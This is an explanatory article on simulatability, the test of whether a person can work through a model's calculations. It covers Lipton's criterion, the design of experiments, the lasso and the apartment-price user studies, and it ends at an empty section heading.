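# Simulatability as a test of whether a model is interpretable, and the experiments that measured it on people

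## What simulatability asks of a model

Simulatability is a criterion for whether a machine learning model is interpretable. A model meets it if a person can take an input and the numbers that make up the model and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output. The criterion comes from Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Researchers at the time often advertised their models as interpretable without saying what they meant. With simulatability, the word had one meaning that experimenters could test, by showing people a model and checking whether they got its output right. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2022.

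### The kinds of model

A learning algorithm takes a large set of examples, each an input paired with an output, and returns a trained model, which is a procedure that predicts the output for inputs outside that set. The 2018 journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes training in these terms and gives the example of a model that estimates the probability that a CT scan shows a tumour. A feature is one input variable of a model, such as the number of bathrooms in an apartment. A model's parameters are the numbers that the algorithm sets during training.

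In a linear regression the parameters are coefficients, one for each feature, plus a constant, the intercept. The model's output is a weighted sum, which Molnar, in *Linear Regression*, a textbook chapter, writes in the standard notation. Without its error term the formula is

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

where the $x$'s are the features, the $\beta$'s are the coefficients and $\beta_0$ is the intercept. Suppose a model of apartment prices has an intercept of 100,000 dollars and coefficients of 2,000 dollars per square metre and 50,000 dollars per bathroom. For an apartment of 60 square metres with one bathroom, it outputs 100,000 + 120,000 + 50,000, or 270,000 dollars.

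Logistic regression is the counterpart for yes-or-no questions. It computes the same sort of weighted sum, $z$, and then uses the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$ to turn it into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of a yes. The prediction is usually yes when that number exceeds 0.5.

A decision tree is a flow chart that requires no sum. Each branching point compares a feature with a threshold (is the patient's diastolic blood pressure over 150?), and the answers lead down one path to an endpoint that holds the output.

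A neural network also uses weighted sums, arranged in layers. Each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed formula called the activation function, and passes the result to the next layer. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a neuron whose weighted sum is −2.0 passes on about 0.12, the same value the logistic regression formula gives for −2.0. So a neuron of this type is a small logistic regression. No single step in such a network is harder than the steps above, but there are far more of them.

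### Lipton's criterion and the claim he disputed

Lipton was disputing the common claim that linear models (the family that includes linear and logistic regression) are interpretable and neural networks are black boxes. He had already criticized it a year earlier in a KDnuggets essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015). His example was a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of features. A reader might expect sugar intake to have a positive coefficient and exercise a negative one. But if the features also include blood glucose, which predicts diabetes much better, training will shift the weight there, and a feature that ought to have a positive coefficient can end up with a negative one. A reader who took the coefficients at face value would misunderstand diabetes, and might not understand much about the model either, because there are thousands of them.

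In the 2016 paper, Lipton addressed this complaint by separating transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is information about a model's output that need not show how the model computed it. He then divided transparency according to whether one looks at the whole model, its parts or the algorithm that trained it.

Simulatability is transparency of the whole model, which Lipton calls the strictest sense of transparency. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits restrict its meaning enough that the criterion still favours small models over large ones of any type.

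Decomposability is transparency of a model's parts, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For instance, a coefficient might represent the strength of the association between a feature and the output. Lipton warns against relying too heavily on this interpretation, because the coefficient that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

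Algorithmic transparency concerns training. One can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which have many layers.

Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, images that highlight the pixels an output depends on most, and lists of similar cases (this tumour looks malignant because it resembles these others). Lipton points out that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. They explain their decisions afterwards, and the explanations may have little to do with how they reached them.

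Whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks depends on which of these definitions is used. They are more interpretable in the sense of algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with enough features is not simulatable, and it is not decomposable if engineers have processed the features so heavily that nobody can say what each one means. Neural networks do better on some kinds of post-hoc explanation. Lipton concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the term.

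*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a much broader survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), adopts Lipton's three levels but nests them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. It counts a neural network with a single neuron as simulatable, but not a system of simple rules if there are too many of them. Lipton's wording gives the nesting some support, since he describes decomposability as the less strict notion, but the nesting doesn't follow from his definitions. A person can multiply and add three numbers without knowing what any of them measures, so a model could be simulatable without being decomposable. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, by Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), asked people to work out the outputs of models that were candidates for simulatability but had meaningless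 features. The models were trained on synthetic data, with features named only by letters so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of a subject.

### Carrying out the computation, or predicting the output

Slack and colleagues follow Lipton closely, defining simulatability as a person's ability to run a model without a computer and get the correct output for a given input. They give the example of a defence attorney who wants to verify that a client's risk score from a model is correct.

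Other researchers use the word differently. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) calls a model simulatable when "a person can predict its behavior on new inputs". The person doesn't have to work through the model's calculations or see its parameters. The idea is older than this use of the word. Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* quotes a definition of interpretability itself as the degree to which a human can consistently predict a model's result.

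It is easy to confuse the first reading with the second. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) credits Lipton with requiring that a person reproduce the output within a reasonable time and margin of error. Lipton's definition includes a time limit but no error margin, and it hardly needs one, because a person who correctly carries out every calculation can be off only by rounding. With a margin, a well-informed estimate will also pass.

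A model can be simulatable on one reading and not on the other. Suppose a neural network sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and is right nine times in ten. Someone who has never seen the network can read the reviews, judge them, and match its output about nine times in ten. On the second reading the network seems highly simulatable, yet the person knows nothing about it and could not compute its output. Conversely, a person with a calculator and a clear worksheet may compute a model's output without error and still be unable to predict its answer to the next input before working through it. Hase and Bansal value prediction because it indicates that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. The film review example shows that it indicates this only if the experiment has ruled out other ways of predicting correctly.

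In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made prediction an experimental task. They wanted evidence of interpretability, not the attitude that one knows it on sight, and they proposed three grades of evidence: experiments with real users on real tasks, experiments with people on simplified tasks, and measurements that involve no people but use a proxy such as the number of features. Forward simulation belongs to the middle grade. The experimenter gives a participant an explanation and an input, and the participant predicts the model's output, even if that output is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed counterfactual simulation, in which the participant sees an input and its output and says what change to the input would produce a different output that the experimenter names. Later experimenters mostly used the reverse task, which Slack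 and colleagues call a "what if" task: the experimenter slightly changes an input the participant has already seen, and the participant predicts the model's new output.

Doshi-Velez and Kim allow "explanation" to mean either the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box. If participants get the model itself, with all its coefficients, forward simulation is a fair test of Lipton's criterion. If they get a post-hoc account, the result is evidence about that account, and the model can be arbitrarily large.

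By 2026 many papers used the word only in this last sense. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, define simulatability as how well humans can predict a model's outputs from its explanations, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives nearly the same definition. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents this as the original sense, citing work from 2020 and 2024 but not Lipton's 2016 definition. The predictor also no longer has to be a person. *ConSim* (2025) defines simulatability as the accuracy with which a predictor guesses another model's outputs, and it uses a language model as the predictor, though the usual choice is a human. Lipton's sense is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a human can reasonably inspect all of it at once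 and calculate its output, so it limits the depth of its decision trees.

So a recent paper may report a high simulatability score for an explanation of a neural network, even though no one could work through the network itself in a lifetime. The score can be useful, but it does not make the network interpretable in Lipton's sense.

### What a test has to fix

Lipton's definition does not specify the details of an experiment. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability, so anyone who runs a test has to design one.

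The definition refers to "a person", but a model that one group of people can simulate may be too difficult for another. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that even a linear regression may need further explanation for a non-expert audience. Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 participants online and assumed no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because their explanations involved conditional probabilities.

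Tests of simulatability also differ in what the person sees, which might be the model's bare coefficients, a worksheet with a blank for every intermediate result, or some past inputs and outputs with no view of the model's inside. It also matters whether this material reveals the answer. Hase and Bansal observe that LIME, which explains one output of a complex model by fitting a simple linear model around it, displays a predicted probability that usually gives the output away. They therefore tested people on different inputs from the ones whose outputs had been explained to them.

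Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a user making a decision at a hospital bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a user doing scientific work may have hours. An experimenter can set a time limit or, as Slack and colleagues did, record how long people take.

In a simulation task, a participant's answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Participants can easily forget this, so Hong and Roth explicitly told theirs to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. Yes-or-no outputs are simple to score. When the output is a price, hardly anyone will guess the exact figure, so the natural measure is the simulation error, the absolute difference between the model's output and the participant's guess.

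Finally, an experiment must establish what score a participant could earn without using the model. Slack and colleagues chose their inputs so that half the correct answers were yes, and so that the small change in the "what if" task altered the output half the time. Participants who always gave the same answer, or always repeated the previous one, could therefore do no better than 50 percent. For numerical outputs, the equivalent baseline is the simulation error of someone who guesses the average price every time.

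Participants who predict the true answer are harder to guard against than those who guess at random, because a good model's outputs are mostly correct. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of inputs on which the model was right and wrong, so that a participant who always gave the true answer would score 50 percent. They also measured how well people predicted the model before seeing any explanations. The averages were already about 63 percent on film reviews and 71 percent on a task of predicting incomes from personal records. Without that first measurement, researchers could have credited all of this accuracy to the explanations. Balancing the inputs does not fully solve the problem, however. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balanced their inputs in the same way and used language models as the predictors. On several datasets, these predictors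 scored above 70 percent when given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. Even a predictor that matches all of the model's correct outputs must also match at least 40 percent of its mistakes to reach that score.

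## Why the criterion favours small models

### From a time limit to a limit on steps

Lipton's criterion includes a time limit, and people calculate slowly. Suppose a person with paper and a pocket calculator takes $t$ seconds over each step and has $T$ seconds in all. The person can complete at most $T/t$ steps, so a model that needs $n$ steps for one input is simulatable only if

$$n \le T/t$$

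The limit is the same whether the steps belong to a regression, a decision tree or a neural network.

A linear model with $k$ features needs $k$ multiplications and $k$ additions to sum the products and the intercept. At ten seconds a step, a model of apartment prices takes 40 seconds to work through with two features and 160 seconds with eight. A model with 1,000 features takes more than five and a half hours.

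A small neural network might have five inputs, three hidden units (the neurons between input and output) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies each of the five inputs by a weight, and the output unit does the same with the three results, which makes 18 multiplications. There are also 18 additions if every unit adds a constant. If the activation function replaces negative sums with zero, the hidden units add three sign checks. The total is 39 steps, or six and a half minutes, about a fiftieth of the work the 1,000-feature linear model requires.

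Ten seconds per step is an assumption, and people will disagree about what counts as a reasonable total time, though Lipton expects them to differ by no more than several orders of magnitude. A one-minute limit allows six steps, which rules out the eight-feature model, while an eight-hour working day allows 2,880, enough even for the model with 1,000 features. Both limits rule out a network with a billion weights, which would take more than 600 years. Some time limit is essential because, as Honegger (2018) points out in the master's thesis *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, almost any model could count as interpretable if the reader had infinite time.

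Mistakes further limit how large a model a person can simulate. If a person gets each step right 99 times in 100, and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing $n$ steps without a mistake is $0.99^n$. That is about 85 percent for the eight-feature model, 68 percent for the small network, and two in a billion for the model with 1,000 features. Checking each step would reduce mistakes but take more time.

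The limits of working memory also favour small models. A person who writes down every intermediate result doesn't have to remember much, but Lipton's definition begins with a stronger requirement, that a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". Honegger considers this hard to achieve in practice because models soon outgrow short-term memory. How soon this happens depends partly on how the model is presented, since a reader can hold a named concept or one trend in a chart as a single item, which psychologists call a cognitive chunk.

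### Total size and the work of one prediction

A model can be too large to contemplate at once and still be quick to work through for a single input. Decision trees are the clearest case. A full binary tree of depth $d$, in which every branching point has two branches and every path has $d$ comparisons, has $2^{d+1}-1$ nodes. At depth 10, it has 2,047 nodes (1,023 branching points and 1,024 endpoints). But an input passes through only one branching point at each level, so a person needs only ten comparisons to find the output. Each further level roughly doubles the size of the tree but adds only one comparison, so at depth 20 the tree has more than two million nodes and a prediction takes 20 comparisons.

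Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. The tree of depth 10 is easy to simulate in terms of computation but not size.

Which subtype matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A patient who wants to check that a hospital's tree put her in the right risk group has to follow only her own path. An official who must approve the tree for all patients has to know the other paths too, and one patient's path covers less than one percent of the branching points. A "what if" question, such as what would have happened had the patient's blood pressure been lower, may also require her to follow a path other than her own.

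In a linear model, the two subtypes of simulatability, based on the model's size and on the computation needed for a prediction, usually coincide because every coefficient enters every sum. They differ when most features are zero for any given input. A model that scores texts by the words they contain may have 20,000 coefficients, but scoring a text of 100 words requires at most 100 of them.

### How the lasso makes a linear model small

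Lipton illustrates the effect of size by comparing two linear models trained on the same inputs, one dense and one sparse. Both compute a weighted sum, but most of the sparse model's coefficients are zero, so a person can skip those terms. With 1,000 features and eight nonzero coefficients, the calculation takes 16 steps instead of 2,000.

Ordinary linear regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared error on the training examples, and on real data these are hardly ever exactly zero. The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients. For $m$ training examples with outputs $y_i$ and features $x_{ij}$, it minimizes

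$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}|\beta_j|$$

The first term measures how badly the model fits the data. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

To see why this produces zeros, take a single feature, scaled so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1. Let $b$ be the coefficient that ordinary regression would choose. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimize is then

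$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta-b)^2+\lambda|\beta|$$

Suppose $b$ is positive. As $\beta$ rises from zero, the fit at first improves at the rate $b$ while the penalty grows at the rate $\lambda$. If $b$ is no larger than $\lambda$, the improvement never pays for the penalty, and the best coefficient is exactly zero. If $b$ is larger, it pays to raise $\beta$ until the rate of improvement, $b-\beta$, has fallen to $\lambda$, which happens at $\beta=b-\lambda$. Negative coefficients work the same way in mirror image, so the general solution is

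$$\hat{\beta}=\operatorname{sign}(b)\,\max(|b|-\lambda,\,0)$$

With several uncorrelated features, the formula applies to each one separately. If $\lambda$ is 10, ordinary coefficients of 50, 12, 6 and −3 become 40, 2, 0 and 0, so the model loses half its features. A penalty of $\lambda\beta^2/2$ is tiny near zero, so it shrinks each coefficient to $b/(1+\lambda)$ without setting it to zero, and the person has as many multiplications to do as before. Correlated features need a more complicated calculation, but the lasso still sets some coefficients to zero.

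This is why the lasso became a standard way to make linear models interpretable. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) says that interpretability in linear models often means sparsity, and lists the lasso first among the methods for training sparse regressions. Scoring systems also make the remaining steps easier. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes them as sparse linear models with whole-number coefficients, so a person can often add up the score without a calculator.

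The lasso doesn't guarantee a simulatable model, however. The number of features it keeps depends on $\lambda$, and a value chosen for accuracy may leave hundreds. Small models can also take longer to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compares 16 methods on 216 datasets, reports that methods that explicitly optimize for sparsity take significantly longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax".

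### No class of model is interpretable in itself

Because the cap on steps applies to every kind of model, Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A linear model with enough features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) similarly suggests that a very simple support vector machine may be more interpretable than a very complex decision tree, although researchers usually treat these classifiers, which separate two classes with a boundary, as black boxes.

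Many researchers still judge whether a model is interpretable by its class, and treat size as a caveat. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a short history of the field, counts linear regressions and decision trees as interpretable, but says they become much less so when the regression has hundreds of features and complex interactions or the tree is deep. It suggests the lasso for regressions and pruning to shorten trees.

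Honegger proposes limits on how large a model can be for a person of normal cognition to simulate it. A linear regression can have at most two variables, and a decision tree can have a maximum depth of 2 and four endpoints. He bases these figures on the limits of human cognition and memory, not on an experiment. They are far stricter than the time argument requires. The two-variable regression takes four steps and the tree takes two comparisons. An eight-feature regression would exceed Honegger's limit, although a person with a calculator could finish it in under three minutes.

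*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also limits the depth of its trees, but it classifies models differently from Lipton. It lists decision trees under simulatability and linear models under decomposability, including those trained with the lasso, Lipton's example of simulatability. It uses sparsity and size as proxies for the interpretability of linear models and trees respectively, and it holds that there is no consistent, objective way to compare interpretability across such different classes.

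Step counts are hard to use as a common scale because some kinds of step are harder than others. Ten comparisons are fewer steps than 18 multiplications, but checking whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150 is also easier than multiplying 3.7 by 0.82. This hardly matters when the counts are very different, as they are for the small network and the 1,000-feature regression. When the counts are closer, one would have to measure how long each kind of step takes people and how many errors they make, as later experimenters did when they compared operation counts with people's performance.

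### Calculating without understanding

A person with a worksheet can calculate the model's price for an apartment without knowing why the model adds 50,000 dollars for a bathroom. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) quotes a definition of comprehensibility as "the ability to understand the logic behind a prediction", which seems to require more than this calculation. If interpretability means that kind of understanding, a small model may not be interpretable.

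Lipton's wording is compatible with this objection. He makes simulatability a requirement for full understanding, which does not imply that everyone who completes the calculations understands the model. Some people, such as a defence attorney who wants to verify a client's risk score, need only the calculation.

The objection is more serious when a model is small because its features are complicated. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as neural networks. A person can work through a linear model with four such features in only eight steps, but may learn little beyond the output.

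People can also understand a model that takes too long to calculate. For example, a model that counts the yeses on a questionnaire with 1,000 yes-or-no questions is a linear model with 1,000 coefficients, all equal to 1. Adding up the answers is tedious, but anyone can describe the model in a sentence and predict what will happen if one answer changes. A large number of steps usually does make a trained model hard to understand, because its coefficients rarely follow such a simple pattern and a reader has to take in each one separately.

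### Coefficients that change sign

The coefficients of a small model can also mislead people about the world, as in Lipton's example of vaccination and flu risk. Four invented apartments show how a coefficient can change sign when the model gains a feature:

| Size (square metres) | Bathrooms | Price (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 130,000 |
| 80 | 2 | 200,000 |
| 90 | 2 | 230,000 |

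A regression on the number of bathrooms alone has an intercept of 15,000 dollars and adds 100,000 dollars per bathroom, because the average price is 115,000 dollars with one bathroom and 215,000 with two. Adding size as a feature lets the regression fit all four prices exactly, with coefficients of 3,000 dollars per square metre and minus 20,000 dollars per bathroom. The bathroom coefficient was positive in the first model because apartments with more bathrooms were also larger.

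A person can easily simulate either model. Someone who subtracts 20,000 dollars for each bathroom gets exactly the second model's output, even if the coefficient seems wrong to them. The changing sign is therefore an objection to decomposability, which requires each coefficient to have an intuitive meaning, rather than to simulatability. It also counts against the assumption that a smaller model is always easier to interpret correctly, because when the lasso drops a feature, the coefficients of related features may absorb part of its effect.

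Sparse models can also include features that have nothing to do with the outcome. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compares a lasso-penalised logistic regression with gradient boosted trees, which add up many trees, each trained to reduce the errors of those before it. The test used mortality data and an outcome that should have depended only on age and body mass index. When the true relationship was even moderately non-linear, the regression began to use irrelevant features because a weighted sum could not fit the curve. The paper concludes that the boosted trees are preferable even where the regression is equally accurate, because their connection to the training data is more interpretable.

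That is a different sense of the word from Lipton's. A typical boosted model has far too many trees for a person to work through, so it is less simulatable than a sparse regression even if it identifies the relevant features more reliably. The regression is better for checking an output by hand, though the trees may be better for learning what affects mortality.

### When people prefer the larger model

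Some of the evidence against small models comes from a survey of students. In *User-Oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability* (2011), Allahyari and Lavesson asked students about decision trees and sets of rules produced by various algorithms. They ranked the models from the answers using the analytic hierarchy process, which derives an overall order from comparisons between pairs. The students found trees more understandable than rules. On at least one of the two datasets, more complex models ranked as less understandable, as the size argument predicts. But participants sometimes judged larger models more understandable, and later researchers have cited the survey mainly for this result.

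*User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Dumas and Frénay, 2019) classifies the survey as a "compare" task, in which people see two or more models and choose the most interpretable one. It distinguishes this from a "classify" task, which is a simulation task. The students in the survey did not have to do a simulation task, so the survey did not test simulatability.

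People might well give different answers in the two tasks. A doctor may distrust a tree with three questions because it ignores symptoms she considers important, and prefer a tree with ten questions that includes them. She would still take longer to work through the larger tree and have more chances to make a mistake. The survey is evidence against using size to measure how understandable people find a model, which is often what developers mean by "interpretable". It therefore doesn't refute the claim that larger models are harder to simulate.

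### A formal property or a fact about people

These objections leave open whether examining only the model can show that it is interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted proxies such as the number of features, but according to Honegger's summary, a proxy works best when someone has already tested that class of model on people.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, give formal analysis a larger role. They begin with a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time or computing power. For this user they set three premises:

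- The model and the user must agree on what each concept means.
- The model's output must depend only on those concepts.
- The model must combine the concepts in a way that the user can feasibly reason about.

The third premise covers simulatability. Barbiero and colleagues say it rules out, for example, a rule with a thousand conditions, which may be well defined but which no human can meaningfully process.

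They turn each premise into a mathematical condition by specifying changes that must leave something about the model the same. For a user who can reason only about linear functions, the condition is that averaging the outputs at equal distances on either side of a point must give the output at that point:

$$f(c)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(c+\delta)+f(c-\delta)\big)$$

The function $f(c)=c$ satisfies this condition, but for $f(c)=c^2$ the average is $c^2+\delta^2$, which is too large. Anyone can check such a condition by calculation, so Barbiero and colleagues hold that, once the premises are fixed, a model's degree of interpretability is a formal property that does not require a user study.

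This condition doesn't limit size, which is a problem for simulatability. A linear function of 1,000 concepts satisfies it just as well as a linear function of two. Excluding the larger function requires another premise about how many concepts the user can handle. The framework allows such a premise, since one of its other conditions requires the output to stay the same when a particular concept changes, which removes that concept from the calculation. But it doesn't specify how many concepts should remain, and Barbiero and colleagues reject sparsity as a universal requirement because it is useful in only some domains.

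The same problem arises in Barbiero and colleagues' analysis of Steerling-8B, a language model whose internal representations include about 33,000 concepts learned under human supervision. They found that its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of these, which they considered too many for a person to inspect directly. When they reduced the number to 16 as a demonstration, the predictions got worse. They measured the model's dependence on 500 concepts, but whether 500 is too many depends on what people can manage. Even with 16 concepts, nobody could simulate Steerling-8B in Lipton's sense, because a large neural network computes the concepts from the text.

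Barbiero and colleagues agree that the choice of premises depends on the user and that researchers should assess it through user studies or qualitative analysis. They also accept that a user study could refute the claim that a human can correctly predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. So they disagree with those who insist on experiments mainly about what remains to be tested after the premises are fixed.

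In Lipton's criterion, $n \le T/t$, $n$ is the number of steps the model takes on a given input, $t$ is the time a person needs for each step, and $T$ is the time allowed. Anyone can count $n$, but $t$ has to be measured on people, and $T$ depends on the purpose. We can therefore establish by counting that the eight-feature model of apartment prices takes four times as many steps as the two-feature model, but it takes an experiment to find out how much worse people will be at predicting its output.

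## Apartment prices: predicting a linear model with two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues measured how much worse people are at predicting a linear model's output when the model has eight features instead of two. They circulated a preprint in 2018 and published the final version in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. They ran four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 participants in all, and registered their hypotheses before each one so that readers could tell which comparisons they had planned before seeing the data. Only the first two experiments included a simulation task. The other two tested whether people follow a model and notice its mistakes.

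Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hold that people's behaviour must define what is interpretable. In their view, researchers cannot vary or measure interpretability directly, so they can only vary things that might affect it, such as the number of features, and measure things it might affect, such as how well people predict a model's output.

### The two models and the four conditions

The apartments were sold on the Upper West Side of New York City between 2013 and 2015, and the data came from StreetEasy, a property website. Each apartment had eight features: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, square footage, days on the market, maintenance fee, distance from the subway and distance from a school.

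The two-feature model uses only bathrooms and square footage, the most predictive features. To build the eight-feature model, the researchers kept the smaller model's intercept and both of its coefficients, then fitted coefficients for the other six features. They rounded all the coefficients to make them easier to read. Both models explain 82 percent of the variance in selling prices, and the six extra features do not noticeably improve accuracy.

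The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, presented as clear or as a black box. The clear versions showed the coefficients. The black-box versions showed only arrows from the features into a box labelled "model", so participants knew which features the model used but not how much each one counted. A fifth group estimated selling prices without a model. Everyone, including the people whose model used only two features, saw all eight feature values for every apartment.

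Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. The researchers recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and paid each a flat $2.50. The instructions in the clear conditions explained the model in plain English (each bathroom is worth $350,000, and so on). Before starting, all participants had to correctly answer a question about how many features the model used.

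In the training phase, participants with a model saw its output for each of ten apartments, estimated the selling price themselves and then learned the actual price. In the testing phase, they saw twelve new apartments. For each one, they first did the simulation task, which was to guess the model's output on a slider from zero to $3 million. They then saw the output and estimated the selling price themselves. The simulation results cover only the first ten of these apartments, because the last two had odd layouts that the researchers included to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes.

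People in the black-box conditions could base their guesses on examples of the model's outputs. They had ten from the training phase and got another after every guess. Someone who noticed that a second bathroom seemed to add several hundred thousand dollars could use that on the next apartment without seeing a coefficient.

### Giving every condition the same prices

The two-feature and eight-feature models would normally output different prices for the same apartment. If one group had seen mostly low prices and another mostly high ones, a difference in simulation error might have come from the prices rather than the number of features. To prevent this, the researchers rounded every output to the nearest $100,000. For the training phase and the first ten test apartments, they used only apartments for which the two models' rounded outputs agreed. Everyone with a model therefore saw the same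 apartments with the same outputs, and the conditions differed only in how the screen presented the model.

The researchers also chose apartments on which the model's errors were representative. They drew 5,000 random sets of ten apartments and averaged the largest error across the sets, then the second largest, and so on. These averages, which ranged from $500,000 too low to $300,000 too high, became the targets. For each target, they picked one apartment for training and one for testing. This makes it harder to score well on the simulation task by knowing about property, because an accurate estimate of the selling price is often a poor guess at the model's prediction.

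### One apartment by hand

With $b$ bathrooms and $s$ square feet, the two-feature model's output in dollars is

$$\hat{y} = -260{,}000 + 350{,}000\,b + 1{,}000\,s$$

The instructions call the intercept an "adjustment factor" and tell participants to subtract it. One of the test apartments has two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet. The bathrooms contribute $700,000 and the floor area $1,240,000, and subtracting $260,000 leaves $1,680,000. Participants saw this rounded to $1.7 million, which was also the apartment's sale price.

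The eight-feature model starts with the same sum and adds six more terms. Their coefficients follow from the feature values and outputs that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list for every apartment. For the same apartment, the full calculation is:

| Term | Value | Coefficient (dollars) | Contribution (dollars) | Running total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment factor | | | −260,000 | −260,000 |
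| Bathrooms | 2 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 440,000 |
| Square feet | 1,240 | 1,000 | 1,240,000 | 1,680,000 |
| Bedrooms | 2 | 90,000 | 180,000 | 1,860,000 |
| Total rooms | 4.5 | −25,000 | −112,500 | 1,747,500 |
| Days on the market | 14 | −200 | −2,800 | 1,744,700 |
| Maintenance fee (dollars) | 906 | −110 | −99,660 | 1,645,040 |
| Miles from the subway | 0.178 | 100,000 | 17,800 | 1,662,840 |
| Miles from a school | 0.225 | 100,000 | 22,500 | 1,685,340 |

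The output is $1,685,340, which also rounds to $1.7 million. Three of the six extra terms are each close to $100,000 or more, but the negative terms nearly cancel the positive ones, so together they raise the price by only $5,340. The net effect is also small on all ten test apartments that count towards the simulation results, never more than about $75,000, because the researchers had excluded every apartment on which the two models' rounded outputs differed.

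A participant in the clear eight-feature condition could therefore have ignored six of the eight coefficients and still arrived at the right rounded price, but nobody told participants this. Someone who started the whole sum and gave up partway could easily have done worse than someone who stopped after two features. For this apartment, the running total after the bedrooms term is about $175,000 too high.

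### The small clear model was the easiest to predict

The registered hypothesis was that people would best predict the clear model with few features, and the results supported it. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 750 new participants, in case New York's unusual prices had affected the first result. The researchers divided the prices and maintenance fees by ten to match typical US prices, and adjusted the coefficients accordingly. The mean simulation errors that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report are:

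| Condition | Experiment 1 (dollars) | Experiment 2 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | 132,000 | 12,000 |
| Black box, two features | 206,000 | 20,000 |
| Black box, eight features | 239,000 | 22,000 |
| Clear, eight features | 261,000 | 26,000 |

The average selling price was $1.2 million in Experiment 1 and $120,000 in Experiment 2. The error was about 10 or 11 percent of the average price for the clear two-feature model and about 22 percent for the clear eight-feature model, which required four times as many calculation steps.

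Some people guess too high on every apartment, so one person's ten guesses are not independent. The researchers accounted for this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that includes an adjustment for each participant, and compared the clear two-feature condition with the other three conditions together. Simulation error was lower in the clear two-feature condition in both Experiment 1 (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001) and Experiment 2 (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001). A t value is a difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. Differences of ten or twelve standard errors would almost never arise by chance alone.

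Without using the model, a person who guessed $1.2 million for each of the ten test apartments would have missed its rounded outputs by $390,000 on average. The average participant in every condition did better than this, and so had learned something useful. A person who knew each apartment's exact selling price and guessed that would have missed the model's output by about $170,000. Only the group with the clear two-feature model did better, with an average error of $132,000. That result is hard to explain by knowledge of apartments alone, and suggests that many in the group used the coefficients.

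The participants can't all have used the coefficients precisely. If they had done the arithmetic correctly and skipped only the final rounding, their average error would have been at most about $27,000 with two features and $31,000 with eight, so most of the error in both clear conditions had other causes. Some participants may have rounded crudely or made slips, and others probably didn't calculate at all.

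A small pilot for one of the later experiments provides further evidence that people can take in two coefficients. Participants estimated an apartment's selling price before they saw the model and its output for that apartment. Those with the clear two-feature model gave estimates closer to the model's output than participants in the other conditions did (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that they had learned the coefficients from earlier apartments and were applying them from memory. This was a problem for the researchers, who needed estimates that the model had not influenced, but it is roughly what one would expect if a person can contemplate an entire model at once.

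### Eight visible coefficients did not help

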